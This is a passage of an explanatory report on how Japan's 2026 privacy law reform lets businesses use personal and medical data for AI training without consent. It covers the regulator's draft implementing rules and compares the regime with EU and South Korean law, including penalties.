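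The upper house's most useful request for hospitals was for medical guidelines that explain how the exemption relates to doctors' duty of confidentiality and to the ethical guidelines for medical research. It also wanted businesses to respect any stricter rules in other laws. The health ministry had not given a clear answer in the debate, but good guidelines could give a hospital one before it signs a contract.

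Watanabe sees the resolution as a way to put safeguards that parliament left out of the statute into the Commission's rules and guidelines. That is probably why some opponents signed it. But the resolution is a request that the Commission may interpret or decline, and it does not give patients the legal right that the defeated amendment would have created. If the final guidelines let a hospital send names that are hard to delete, a patient could not sue on the ground that the upper house had asked for more.

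## From statute to working rules, July to December 2026

AI developers cannot use the statistics exemption yet. The government promulgated the law on 17 July 2026, but its main part, which includes the exemption and the surcharge, will take effect on a date the cabinet sets by order, no later than July 2028. Until then the old consent rules apply, and the Commission is working out the details parliament left to it.

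### What applies when

Watanabe's July newsletter on the promulgation gives the dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | The government promulgates the law as Act No. 56 |
| 17 January 2027 | Some penalty provisions take effect |
| By July 2028 | The main part takes effect, including the exemption, the surcharge and the new rules on contractors, face data and children |

A company that crawls the web in 2027 still needs consent under Article 20(2) for the sensitive information it collects, unless one of the existing exceptions applies. The new exemption probably won't make that collection lawful later, because it requires a business to publish its notice before collecting. If the company still wants the pages once the law is in force, the safest course is to publish a notice and crawl them again.

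Similarly, hospitals cannot yet send named records to a developer under the sharing route, but they can already work out which data a project needs and remove names from their tables.

### Who decides the remaining details

Cabinet orders, Commission rules and Commission guidelines will complete the law. The orders and rules are binding. In the guidelines, the Commission explains how it interprets the law, but courts may interpret it differently. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, the public normally gets at least 30 days to comment on drafts of all three.

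On 31 July the Commission took up a draft plan for its next steps, *Future Work Following the Passage of the Amendment Act* (2026). On 26 August it followed this with *Overview of Matters to Be Set by Cabinet Orders and Rules* (2026). According to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026), a cabinet order will set how to calculate surcharges, and Commission rules will set the conditions for using data without consent for statistics and AI training. The main open questions divide up like this:

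| Question | Where the answer will be |
|---|---|
| Which bodily features fall under the rules on face data | Cabinet order |
| How to calculate a surcharge | Cabinet order |
| Which statistical and AI work carries little risk of harm | Commission rules |
| What a public notice must contain and how to publish it | Commission rules |
| What data protection systems a foreign recipient needs | Commission rules |
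| When a business may replace individual notice of a leak | Commission rules |
| When a business "needs" the data | Guidelines |
| What counts as due care to prevent a violation | Guidelines |

The Commission alone sets the details of the exemption, so it can decide how much AI development qualifies and change that decision without asking the cabinet.

The Commission's secretariat is presenting its ideas in instalments. The second, its outline of 1 October, covers the statistics exemption, contractors and data leaks. The secretariat put off the improper use of data, enforcement (including the surcharge) and the guidelines to later meetings. Children and face data are in neither group, so the first instalment apparently dealt with them.

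*AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed English account of the 53-page outline. The secretariat labelled the outline a draft, put each proposal to the Commission as a question, and in several places asked whether it had missed anything. The proposals below could therefore still change, and a company that built its compliance system around them now might have to rebuild it.

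### Which AI projects would qualify

The Commission rules will list the kinds of low-risk analysis that can count as statistics creation. Under the secretariat's approach, the model must retain no link to specific individuals, and the developer must have arrangements for areas such as security and deletion.

Suppose two companies train identical pneumonia models on the same hospital's records. The first restricts access to the records and has a schedule for deleting them, while the second keeps them indefinitely on a drive that all its staff can open. Under this approach, only the first company counts as creating statistics.

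This stretches the ordinary meaning of "statistics", but it makes the rule easier to enforce. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a company has a deletion schedule. Finding out whether a model has memorised a patient's notes takes far longer, and the answer may still be uncertain. The Commission could come to mistake good paperwork for evidence that the model is safe.

The approach also makes hospitals depend on developers' arrangements, which they cannot easily see. If a developer's arrangements are inadequate from the start, the hospital has provided patient records without consent, and it would have trouble showing that it took due care if it never checked the arrangements.

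The rules will also have to cover arrangements that are adequate at first but later lapse, for example because a developer runs short of money and dismisses its security staff. The more sensible reading is that the hospital's original transfer was lawful, but the developer must stop using the records until it restores the arrangements. Treating the transfer itself as unlawful would be harsh on the hospital.

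Rijo also mentions a footnote under which the sharing route covers personal data, online identifiers and personal information outside a searchable database. A hospital could therefore send a box of unsorted letters as well as its electronic records.

The secretariat's outline reprints the relevant parts of both parliamentary resolutions, so the Commission will have to reconcile their conflicting requests on how broadly to interpret "statistics creation".

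### A web page for each arrangement

Commission rules will set how a notice must be published, and any contents required beyond the businesses' names and the planned work. The secretariat wants a method that is transparent and easy to search.

According to Rijo, the proposal calls for the details of each sharing arrangement to appear together on one web page that names both the provider and the recipient and that search engines can read. A company can normally place a notice deep inside a long privacy policy or tell search engines to ignore the page, but the proposal would presumably prevent both.

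In the example of the two hospitals and the pneumonia model, a patient could search for her hospital's name and "AI" and find a page describing the project. Few patients will do this, so the proposal is probably more useful to journalists and consumer groups, who could write a small crawler to collect the notices and list which companies receive data from which hospitals. The Commission could use the same method to monitor notices, as the upper house asked it to.

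A register run by the Commission would be simpler for everyone to use. The statute makes businesses responsible for publication, but both houses also asked the Commission to publish information itself. If notices follow a common format, the Commission could build a register from them at little cost.

The proposal does less for people whose information a developer collects from the web. A patient knows which hospital treated her, so she has a name to search for. A man whose sister once wrote about his cancer on a public blog does not know which developers have copied the post. He would have to look through the notices of every company that crawls Japanese websites, and those notices would probably describe their sources only in general terms.

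Businesses also have a reasonable objection. Keidanren warned in 2025 that companies testing an idea may not want to reveal their partners, and under this proposal a competitor could find them with a single search. Disclosure seems a fair condition for using medical records without patients' consent. The case for it is weaker when two retailers pool sales records that reveal almost nothing about anyone. The Commission could let such companies describe their work in less detail, but under the statute it cannot let them withhold their names.

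### Security for the data

A developer that receives patient records has the same basic duty as any other business to keep personal data secure. The practical requirements depend largely on the Commission's general guidelines, which it is revising separately from the reform.

*Privacy Commission to Add Multi-Factor Authentication to Its Security Examples* (2026), an article in the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes the draft that the Commission settled on 28 October. It would add several measures to the examples of how a business can protect data:

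- multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer accounts with the power to change a whole system;
- "zero trust", which means checking every request for access, even from inside the company's own network;
- a ban, in principle, on reusing IDs and passwords.

The Commission took comments from 29 October to 27 November. The measures are examples, so a business could protect its data in other ways. But a business that ignored them all and then lost patient records would find it hard to argue that its security was adequate.

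The Commission has good reason to hurry. According to the same article, it received 830 reports of leaks caused by unauthorised access in the first half of October. In fiscal 2025 it handled 17,139 breach reports from businesses, an average of about 714 per half-month for all causes, including misaddressed letters. The comparison is rough, since one attack on a large contractor can lead to reports from hundreds of its clients. Even so, the October figure is worrying because the reform will move large sets of medical records to new places.

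### Contractors

The ban on contractors using client data beyond the contracted work is in the statute, so the Commission cannot drop it. According to the October outline, the ban will also apply to public bodies when they work as contractors.

The Commission still has to work out the details for contractors that only follow instructions. Their contracts must specify the whole method of handling the data, which is hard for AI services. A company that summarises documents with a language model may replace the model every few months, and each new version may process the text differently. If the Commission counts this as a change of method, the company would need its client's agreement before every update. A more practical rule would require agreement on matters that affect the people the data describes, such as where the company stores prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on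 them.

### Fewer reports of small leaks

Under the current rules, a business that has a reportable leak sends the Commission a preliminary report, normally within three to five days, and a full report later. A leak of sensitive information is reportable even if it affects only one person, so a pharmacy that hands a customer someone else's prescription has to file both reports.

In its January 2026 policy, the Commission had left simpler reporting for further study. The secretariat has now returned to it with proposals for businesses whose procedures an outside body, such as an accredited industry organisation, has checked:

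1. They could skip the preliminary report for a certain range of leaks.
2. If they handed or sent one person's data to the wrong recipient, they could collect the full reports and file them together at regular intervals.

Rijo puts leaks affecting one person at 84% of all reports. If that share held for businesses' reports in fiscal 2025, about 14,400 of the 17,139 would involve just one person. The Commission would save less work than this suggests, because some of those leaks were not simple delivery mistakes and many small businesses will never pay for an outside check. But the Commission has only 237 authorised positions, so even half that saving would free a good deal of time for serious cases.

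The main risk is delay. If faulty software makes a pharmacy chain print the wrong address on thousands of envelopes, the Commission might hear about it weeks later than it does now. On the other hand, a pattern of 300 similar mistakes is easier to recognise in one file than in 300 separate reports. To limit the delay, reporting intervals should be short, and a business should have to report at once when it notices a mistake recurring.

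The secretariat also wants companies to report cyberattacks such as ransomware through a single window, using a common form. The National Cybersecurity Office is coordinating the arrangements.

#### A new duty to report unlawful sharing

One proposal goes in the opposite direction and would require businesses and public bodies to report when they have unlawfully provided personal data to a third party. The current reporting duty covers events such as leaks, losses and damage.

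This could matter a lot for the statistics exemption. Suppose a hospital sends 50,000 records to a developer and discovers a month later that it forgot to publish its notice. Without the notice, the exemption would not apply, so the transfer would be unlawful and the hospital would have to report it to the Commission. A careful hospital will comply with that duty, although a broker that knowingly sells lists to fraud gangs will ignore it.

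The surcharge is lower for businesses that report their own violations. The Commission will need to explain whether the reduction also applies to reports that the law already requires. Excluding these reports would give a business that has broken the rules less reason to come forward, but otherwise the business would get a discount for doing what it had to do. Offering the reduction only for a prompt and complete report would be a reasonable compromise.

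#### When people need not hear about a leak

Commission rules will also define when a business may replace individual notice of a leak with another measure, such as a public announcement. Both houses asked for specific criteria so that businesses cannot interpret the exception in their own favor. The secretariat's example, a leak of internal customer IDs, is an easy case, but the criteria will be harder to write for a leak of purchase histories without names.

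### The surcharge and tax

The secretariat left the calculation of surcharges out of its October outline, but *Public Bodies' "Silos" of Personal Information to Be Reviewed* (2026), another Nihon Jiji Shimbun article, mentions that repeat offenders pay 1.5 times the normal amount and businesses that report themselves pay half. The firm that sold 50,000 patients' records for 10 million yen would owe 15 million yen as a repeat offender, or 5 million yen if it reported itself.

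In its tax reform request for fiscal 2027, the Commission has also asked to stop businesses from deducting surcharges, and interest on late payment, from their taxable income. It argues that a deduction would defeat the purpose of the surcharge, and that surcharges under other laws already cannot be deducted. Parliament would have to amend the corporate and income tax laws to make this change.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the firm pays tax at 30%. The sale raises its tax bill by 3 million yen, which leaves it 7 million yen. The table shows what happens if the Commission then imposes a surcharge of 10 million yen:

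| | Surcharge deductible | Surcharge not deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after tax | 7 million yen | 7 million yen |
| Tax saved by deducting the surcharge | 3 million yen | None |
| Cost of the surcharge after tax | 7 million yen | 10 million yen |
| Final result | 0 | A loss of 3 million yen |

The Commission slightly overstates its argument, because even a deductible surcharge would take away the whole after-tax gain. But its request would turn the surcharge into a modest penalty for first-time offenders, which the statute alone does not impose.

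Disallowing the deduction would do little to offset the low chance of being caught. If the firm has a one in five chance of paying the surcharge, its expected profit after tax is 5.6 million yen with the deduction and 5 million yen without it. Even without the deduction, the sale would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught rose above 70%.

### Notifying the state before sharing sensitive data

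While the Commission prepares to make sharing easier, another part of the government wants to be notified before large transfers. *Japan to Make Organisations Notify the State before Sharing Sensitive Data*, published by the Thai news agency InfoQuest on 5 October 2026, relays a Kyodo News report on plans to amend Japan's economic security law. That law has supported important technologies and supply chains since 2022, and it lets the state check equipment for critical infrastructure in advance.

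Under the plan, organisations that hold large amounts of sensitive data would have to notify the state before passing it to a third party or storing it with an outside cloud company or data centre. The plan covers medical histories, locations, fingerprints, face recognition data, genetic data and financial transactions, a range wider in some ways than the APPI's category of sensitive information. It would apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, depending on how much data they hold.

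The government is worried that hostile actors abroad could use AI to search such datasets for people to watch or blackmail, including those who make important decisions, so it is also considering a system for judging whether a transfer should go ahead. An expert panel was due in late October to start discussing the plan, including penalties for failing to notify. The government aims to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary session of parliament.

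If both laws take effect as planned, a large hospital could share records with an AI developer without asking patients, but would first have to tell the government. During the debate on the privacy bill, the government rejected certification for companies that receive medical records because it would restrict who could enter the market. A security review could also restrict entry. The two positions are compatible, since certification concerns patients' privacy and the review concerns national security, but a patient might well wonder why only national security justifies a check in advance.

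The plan would also partly address Sanseito's concern about foreign companies obtaining Japanese data. But it might not cover small hospitals if each holds too little data to reach the threshold. A developer could still build a large dataset by collecting records from many of them.

### Penalties in the AI law

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI. It lets the government investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but these powers are weak. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen them and add penalties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and Jiji Press thinks the panel had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

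The government had not submitted the bill when the panel presented the outline. The bill reportedly aims to prevent attacks that use AI, so it would not change when a developer may train on personal data. It could still protect such data indirectly, because companies that hold patient records are among the targets of these attacks.

### Data held by public bodies

The Commission is also considering wider use of data inside government. On 28 October it announced a study group on personal information held by ministries, agencies and local governments. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the 12-member group. Its members include officials from the city of Tsukuba and the town of Memuro, and Professor Inatani, who supported the privacy bill as an expert witness.

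Public bodies usually keep personal information within the department that collected it. If a city collects income data to pay a family allowance, another department needs a "substantial reason" to use the same data for a different programme, and officials have to judge each case separately. The Commission thinks this makes it harder to use AI and share data across policy areas while public bodies are short of staff.

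The group will first examine what public bodies do now, then discuss the rules for using data internally and sharing it with other public bodies. It was due to meet for the first time in November and publish interim conclusions around autumn 2027. The Commission has not said whether it expects to change the law or only its guidelines.

This work could affect people more directly than the statistics exemption does. Using a model to find general patterns in residents' incomes involves no decision about any individual resident, but a welfare department that receives a family's income data may use it to decide whether to visit. The study group will therefore need stronger safeguards than a rule limiting data to statistical use.

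A smaller proposal concerns official statistics. *Interim Report on Revising the Statistics Act* (2026), also in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes an internal affairs ministry study group's conclusions, which reached the government's Statistics Commission on 16 November. The group wants the state to be able to request administrative data from local governments and other public agencies, so that it can rely less on survey staff, who are becoming hard to recruit as the population shrinks. The ministry would still have to turn these conclusions into a bill.

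## How Japan's rules compare with those of the EU and South Korea

European law has never required consent for every use of personal data, and EU governments now want to make AI training easier too, so the common claim that Japan is dropping consent while Europe insists on it is wrong. South Korea passed its own exception for AI development six weeks after Japan's reform. The three systems differ less over consent than over who checks a project beforehand, whether people can refuse, and how much a violator may have to pay.

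### Legal grounds in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 6, an organisation needs a legal ground for anything it does with personal data, including collecting it. Consent is one of six grounds. The others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, protecting someone's life, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or someone else.

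The reform changes particular consent rules and leaves the rest of the APPI's structure alone. As Nakazaki points out in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, it does not bring the EU's model to Japan. A Japanese company can still collect ordinary personal information by stating a purpose, whereas a European company needs a legal ground. But a European company can sometimes share data on the basis of legitimate interests, while the APPI has no such general ground and normally requires consent. The statistics exemption therefore loosens Japanese law where it was formally stricter than European law.

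To rely on legitimate interests, a developer has to pass three tests:

1. It has a lawful and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and could not reasonably manage with less.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The third test depends on the facts, including what people would expect and what safeguards the developer uses. People can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

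Meta relied on legitimate interests in 2025 to train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused in May 2025, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The decision shows that a company can train on personal data in Europe without asking for consent, though it was made in urgent proceedings and so did not settle the question for Europe as a whole.

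### The stricter EU rule on sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless a specific exception applies. Sensitive data includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A separate rule covers criminal records. Legitimate interests are not among the Article 9 exceptions, so a developer relying on legitimate interests must also meet one of them, such as explicit consent.

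One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Like Japan's old rule, it is difficult to apply because a developer has to know who published each piece of information. The EU's Court of Justice made compliance harder for crawlers in 2023. It held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies.

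The Cologne court read the prohibition more narrowly for AI training because Meta was not looking for sensitive data about anyone in particular, but another court could well disagree. European law is now about as uncertain for a developer crawling the web as Japanese law was in 2023, and Japan's legal route for collecting data will be much clearer.

The GDPR also lets an organisation use data collected for another purpose to produce statistics, provided it has suitable safeguards. Article 9 allows statistical use of sensitive data where EU or national law provides for it. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the result must not be personal data, and nobody may use it for decisions about a particular person. This is close to the idea behind Japan's exemption, although the GDPR does not state that training an AI model counts as producing statistics.

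The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, will also let developers apply to a national body for a permit to train algorithms on health data. Its rules on reusing health data mostly apply from March 2029. Developers will work with anonymised or pseudonymised records in a secure environment, and patients can opt out. The Japanese government declined to make advance approval, pseudonymised records or a right to refuse general conditions of its exemption.

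### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other digital laws. It would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests when they build or run AI, subject to the usual balancing test. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, without having to give a reason.

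The EU proposal would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI datasets despite a developer's efforts to avoid them. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. These steps closely resemble those that Japan's regulator gave OpenAI in 2023, but the EU would write them into law.

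EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position keeps the idea of a GDPR article allowing AI training on the basis of legitimate interests. Developers often rely on that basis already, so the article would mainly remove a legal doubt. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments rejected a change to the definition of personal data and want standards for pseudonymisation instead.

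Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The vote is poor evidence of their views on AI training, since Germany also objected to the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, the privacy group noyb accused the governments of creating massive loopholes for AI.

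None of these GDPR changes was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described its political camps as still far apart. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text. The AI part of the same package is already in force, but it postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act and did not change the GDPR's rules on training data.

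The EU is also moving to make data easier to use for AI, as Uga said in his May interview, citing the Digital Omnibus. But the European proposal keeps a right to object, which adult patients in Japan will generally lack.

### South Korea's exception for original data

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let organisations use and share pseudonymised data without consent for statistics and scientific research, including commercial research, since 2020. Japan's old law generally did not allow such sharing.

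The remaining problem was data that lose their value without personal details. Bang's *"Data for AI Made Easier to Use"* (2026) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which have to learn from people's posture and small movements as well as recognise objects. Blurring pedestrians can remove this information. Until now, developers could use unblurred footage only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary exemption that lasts two years, or four at most.

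Kwon (2026), in *AI Must Move Towards Innovation While Verifying Safety*, describes sandbox projects from 2026. One records video in a hospital's trauma room without asking unconscious patients first, provided it seeks their consent afterwards and removes identifying details. Another lets delivery robots learn from original video. Kwon accepts that the projects serve the public but points out that the patients and pedestrians never applied to take part in an experiment.

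On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a permanent rule. According to Jang (2026), in *AI Privacy Exception Takes Effect Next March*, the government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027. An organisation will be able to reuse personal information it has lawfully collected to develop or improve AI, without new consent, if it meets three conditions. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) sets them out:

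- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the development difficult.
- The organisation has the required safeguards.
- The project serves the public, society or the interests of the people concerned or others, and the risk of unfair harm is clearly low.

The organisation must meet all three conditions. An English press release from South Korea's regulator puts "or" between the first condition and the public interest, which makes the rule look much broader than it is.

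South Korea's regulator, also called the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has to approve each project before it starts. Bang reports that the PIPC will decide within 30 days, or 15 if it has already approved something similar. It can attach conditions and decides which of the law's ordinary protections to lift for that project, including the limits on sensitive information. It must halt the data use if the organisation breaks a condition, obtained approval dishonestly or fails to start within six months without good reason. The law firm Shin & Kim calls this a "de facto permission regime".

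On 23 November the PIPC published a draft decree with more detail. Organisations would have to name a person responsible for the data and delete the data when they no longer need it, according to Segye Ilbo's *Person in Charge Required When Using Personal Data for AI* (2026). For high-risk projects, they would also have to assess the risks beforehand and strictly control access. The decree could still change before March.

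The Korean rule is narrower than Japan's exemption in the purposes it allows, but may be wider in the results it allows. A Japanese company can train a model purely for profit, as long as the work counts as statistics creation. A Korean company has to show some benefit to others, so JANE's shared advertising algorithm would probably struggle to get approval. However, Korean law does not require the result to be a statistic, so the regulator judges the risk and does not have to decide whether a language model is a set of "trends or properties".

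Japan's sharing route lets a hospital give records to a developer, while the Korean rule mainly lets an organisation reuse data it already holds. BKL advises that passing data to a third party in Korea needs separate analysis. Korean law is not entirely clear on this, because the protections that the PIPC can lift include a restriction on providing data for new purposes.

### The three systems side by side

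The table compares Japan's law once the reform is in force, the GDPR as it stood in December 2026, and South Korea's new AI rule.

| | Japan | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use what | Businesses and public bodies may use shared data and public sensitive information for statistics creation | Any organisation with a legal ground; sensitive data need an additional exception | Organisations may reuse lawfully collected data for AI that meets the three conditions |
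| Notice | A public notice before the work starts, naming both parties if they share data | Normally notice to each person; public information can replace it if individual notice takes disproportionate effort | The organisation's privacy policy, and a summary published by the PIPC |
| Can a person object? | Adults generally need a legal ground, such as unlawful use | Yes, if the ground is legitimate interests, though the developer can sometimes refuse | The general right to ask an organisation to stop apparently remains, with exceptions |
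| Who approves the use? | Nobody in advance | Usually nobody in advance; the developer must be able to justify it | The PIPC, for each project |
| Highest administrative fine | The gain, or 1.5 times the gain for repeat offenders | 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover for serious or repeated violations |

The Japanese regulator's secretariat has proposed that companies name the partners they work with on a searchable page. The EU doesn't require this of companies that rely on legitimate interests, so Japan's notice would be better in this respect. But a European who finds out about the training has a better chance of stopping it than someone in Japan.

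In the earlier pneumonia example, the two Japanese hospitals and the developer have to judge for themselves whether the transfer is lawful. A Korean hospital that wants to train a model on its own original X-rays would have to apply for approval first. This might take a month, but the hospital would then know that the regulator accepts the project. A cautious hospital might prefer waiting to being unsure whether the project is lawful.

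South Korea's rule slightly weakens the Japanese government's argument that certifying recipients would restrict entry to the market, because a 30-day review of one project is much less burdensome than certifying a whole company. The PIPC has not yet decided any applications, so it is unknown whether it can keep to 30 days. If it receives thousands, it will either miss its deadlines or approve projects without reading the applications carefully. Japan could avoid most of that problem by reviewing only projects that use unpublished medical records.

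### The same violation under three sets of fines

South Korea's ordinary ceiling for fines is 3% of turnover. Ahn's *Privacy Protection Shifts to Prevention* (2026) reported in July that the PIPC would be able to impose fines of up to 10% from September for serious or repeated violations.

Take a firm with a turnover of 10 billion yen that sells personal data unlawfully and gains 10 million yen. Suppose that the violation falls under the main fine in each system, that all the firm's turnover counts, and that a euro is worth 180 yen. The EU calculation compares two amounts:

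4% × 10 billion yen = 400 million yen

20 million euros × 180 yen = 3.6 billion yen

The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, so the percentage does not affect a firm of this size. It sets the ceiling only when turnover exceeds 500 million euros (90 billion yen).

| System | Maximum fine | Compared with the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, first violation | 10 million yen | 1 time |
| Japan, repeat offender | 15 million yen | 1.5 times |
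| South Korea, ordinary ceiling | 300 million yen | 30 times |
| South Korea, serious or repeated violation | 1 billion yen | 100 times |
| EU | 3.6 billion yen | 360 times |

These are maximum penalties, and the European one is unrealistic here because it exceeds a third of the firm's yearly turnover and the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate. A more useful benchmark is 50 million yen, the penalty needed to remove the firm's expected profit if its chance of being caught is one in five. European and Korean regulators could impose that amount, which is only 0.5% of the firm's turnover, without coming near their limits, but Japan's surcharge cannot reach it.

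The gap grows with the size of the company. If a company with a turnover of 10 trillion yen made the same gain, the ceiling would be 400 billion yen in the EU and 1 trillion yen in South Korea, but still 10 million yen in Japan. Criminal fines narrow the gap only slightly. Even before the reform, a Japanese court could fine a company up to 100 million yen for disobeying an order from the regulator, but a company can avoid the fine by obeying the order.

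The EU and South Korea can also fine companies for careless security, which Japan's surcharge doesn't cover. The maximum EU fine for breaching the GDPR's specific security duties is 10 million euros or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea raised its fines after large leaks in 2025. Ahn reports that the PIPC will reduce a fine if the company has invested steadily in security or detected and reported a leak quickly. This partly addresses the concern in Japan that fines would tempt companies to hide leaks. The PIPC also plans a fund that would use money from fines to help victims, whereas victims in Japan receive nothing from the surcharge.

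The claim that Japan and the EU have diverged is strongest on enforcement. Japan is moving towards tougher enforcement, but from such a low starting point that its fines remain far smaller than the EU's.

### Personal data that come from Europe

The comparison matters to companies that receive European data because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. In January 2019 the European Commission issued an adequacy decision for Japan, finding its protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. A French retailer can therefore send customer records to a company in Tokyo without special contract clauses or a separate permit. Japan recognised the EU's protection at the same time.

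The decision depends partly on extra rules. As the Japanese regulator's 2025 slides note, companies that receive data from the EU or the UK under an adequacy decision must follow these supplementary rules as well as the APPI. The main ones require a Japanese company to:

- treat information about sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive;
- check and record the purpose for which it received the data, and stay within that purpose;
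- send the data on to another country only with informed consent or equivalent protection, with few exceptions;
- count data as anonymised only if it has destroyed the information that would allow anyone to reverse the process.

Suppose the Tokyo company wants to give the French customers' records to an AI developer under the sharing route. The new articles do not appear to exclude European data, and they lift the APPI's usual purpose limitation. The supplementary rule on purpose limitation weighs against sharing, because the French retailer sent the records for customer service. That rule could be read as only filling in the APPI's ordinary limit, so that it gives way whenever the statute lifts that limit, or as protecting European data from such differences between Japanese and EU law. The second reading fits the rule's aim better, but the Japanese regulator ought to settle the matter in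 its new rules.

Until then, the Tokyo company would be wise to keep European records out of such projects, or to ask the retailer whether it has a legal ground under the GDPR for this use. Hospitals and retailers that hold only Japanese data do not have this problem. The supplementary rules also do not cover pages that a Japanese crawler copies from French websites, because nobody transferred those data under the adequacy decision. The GDPR itself may, however, apply to the crawler's operator, for example if it offers its chatbot to people in France.

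Neither the European Commission nor the European Data Protection Board appears to have published a view on whether the reform affects Japan's adequacy status. The Commission must review adequacy decisions at least every four years. It finished its first review of Japan in April 2023, so the next is due around 2027, possibly before the exemption takes effect.

The lack of consent is unlikely to be a serious obstacle when the EU reviews its adequacy decision for Japan, since the GDPR does not always require consent either. Reviewers would have better reason to ask about the sharing of unpublished medical records. Japan could protect the adequacy decision most simply by excluding European data from the exemption, although Japanese patients might then ask why their records deserve less protection.
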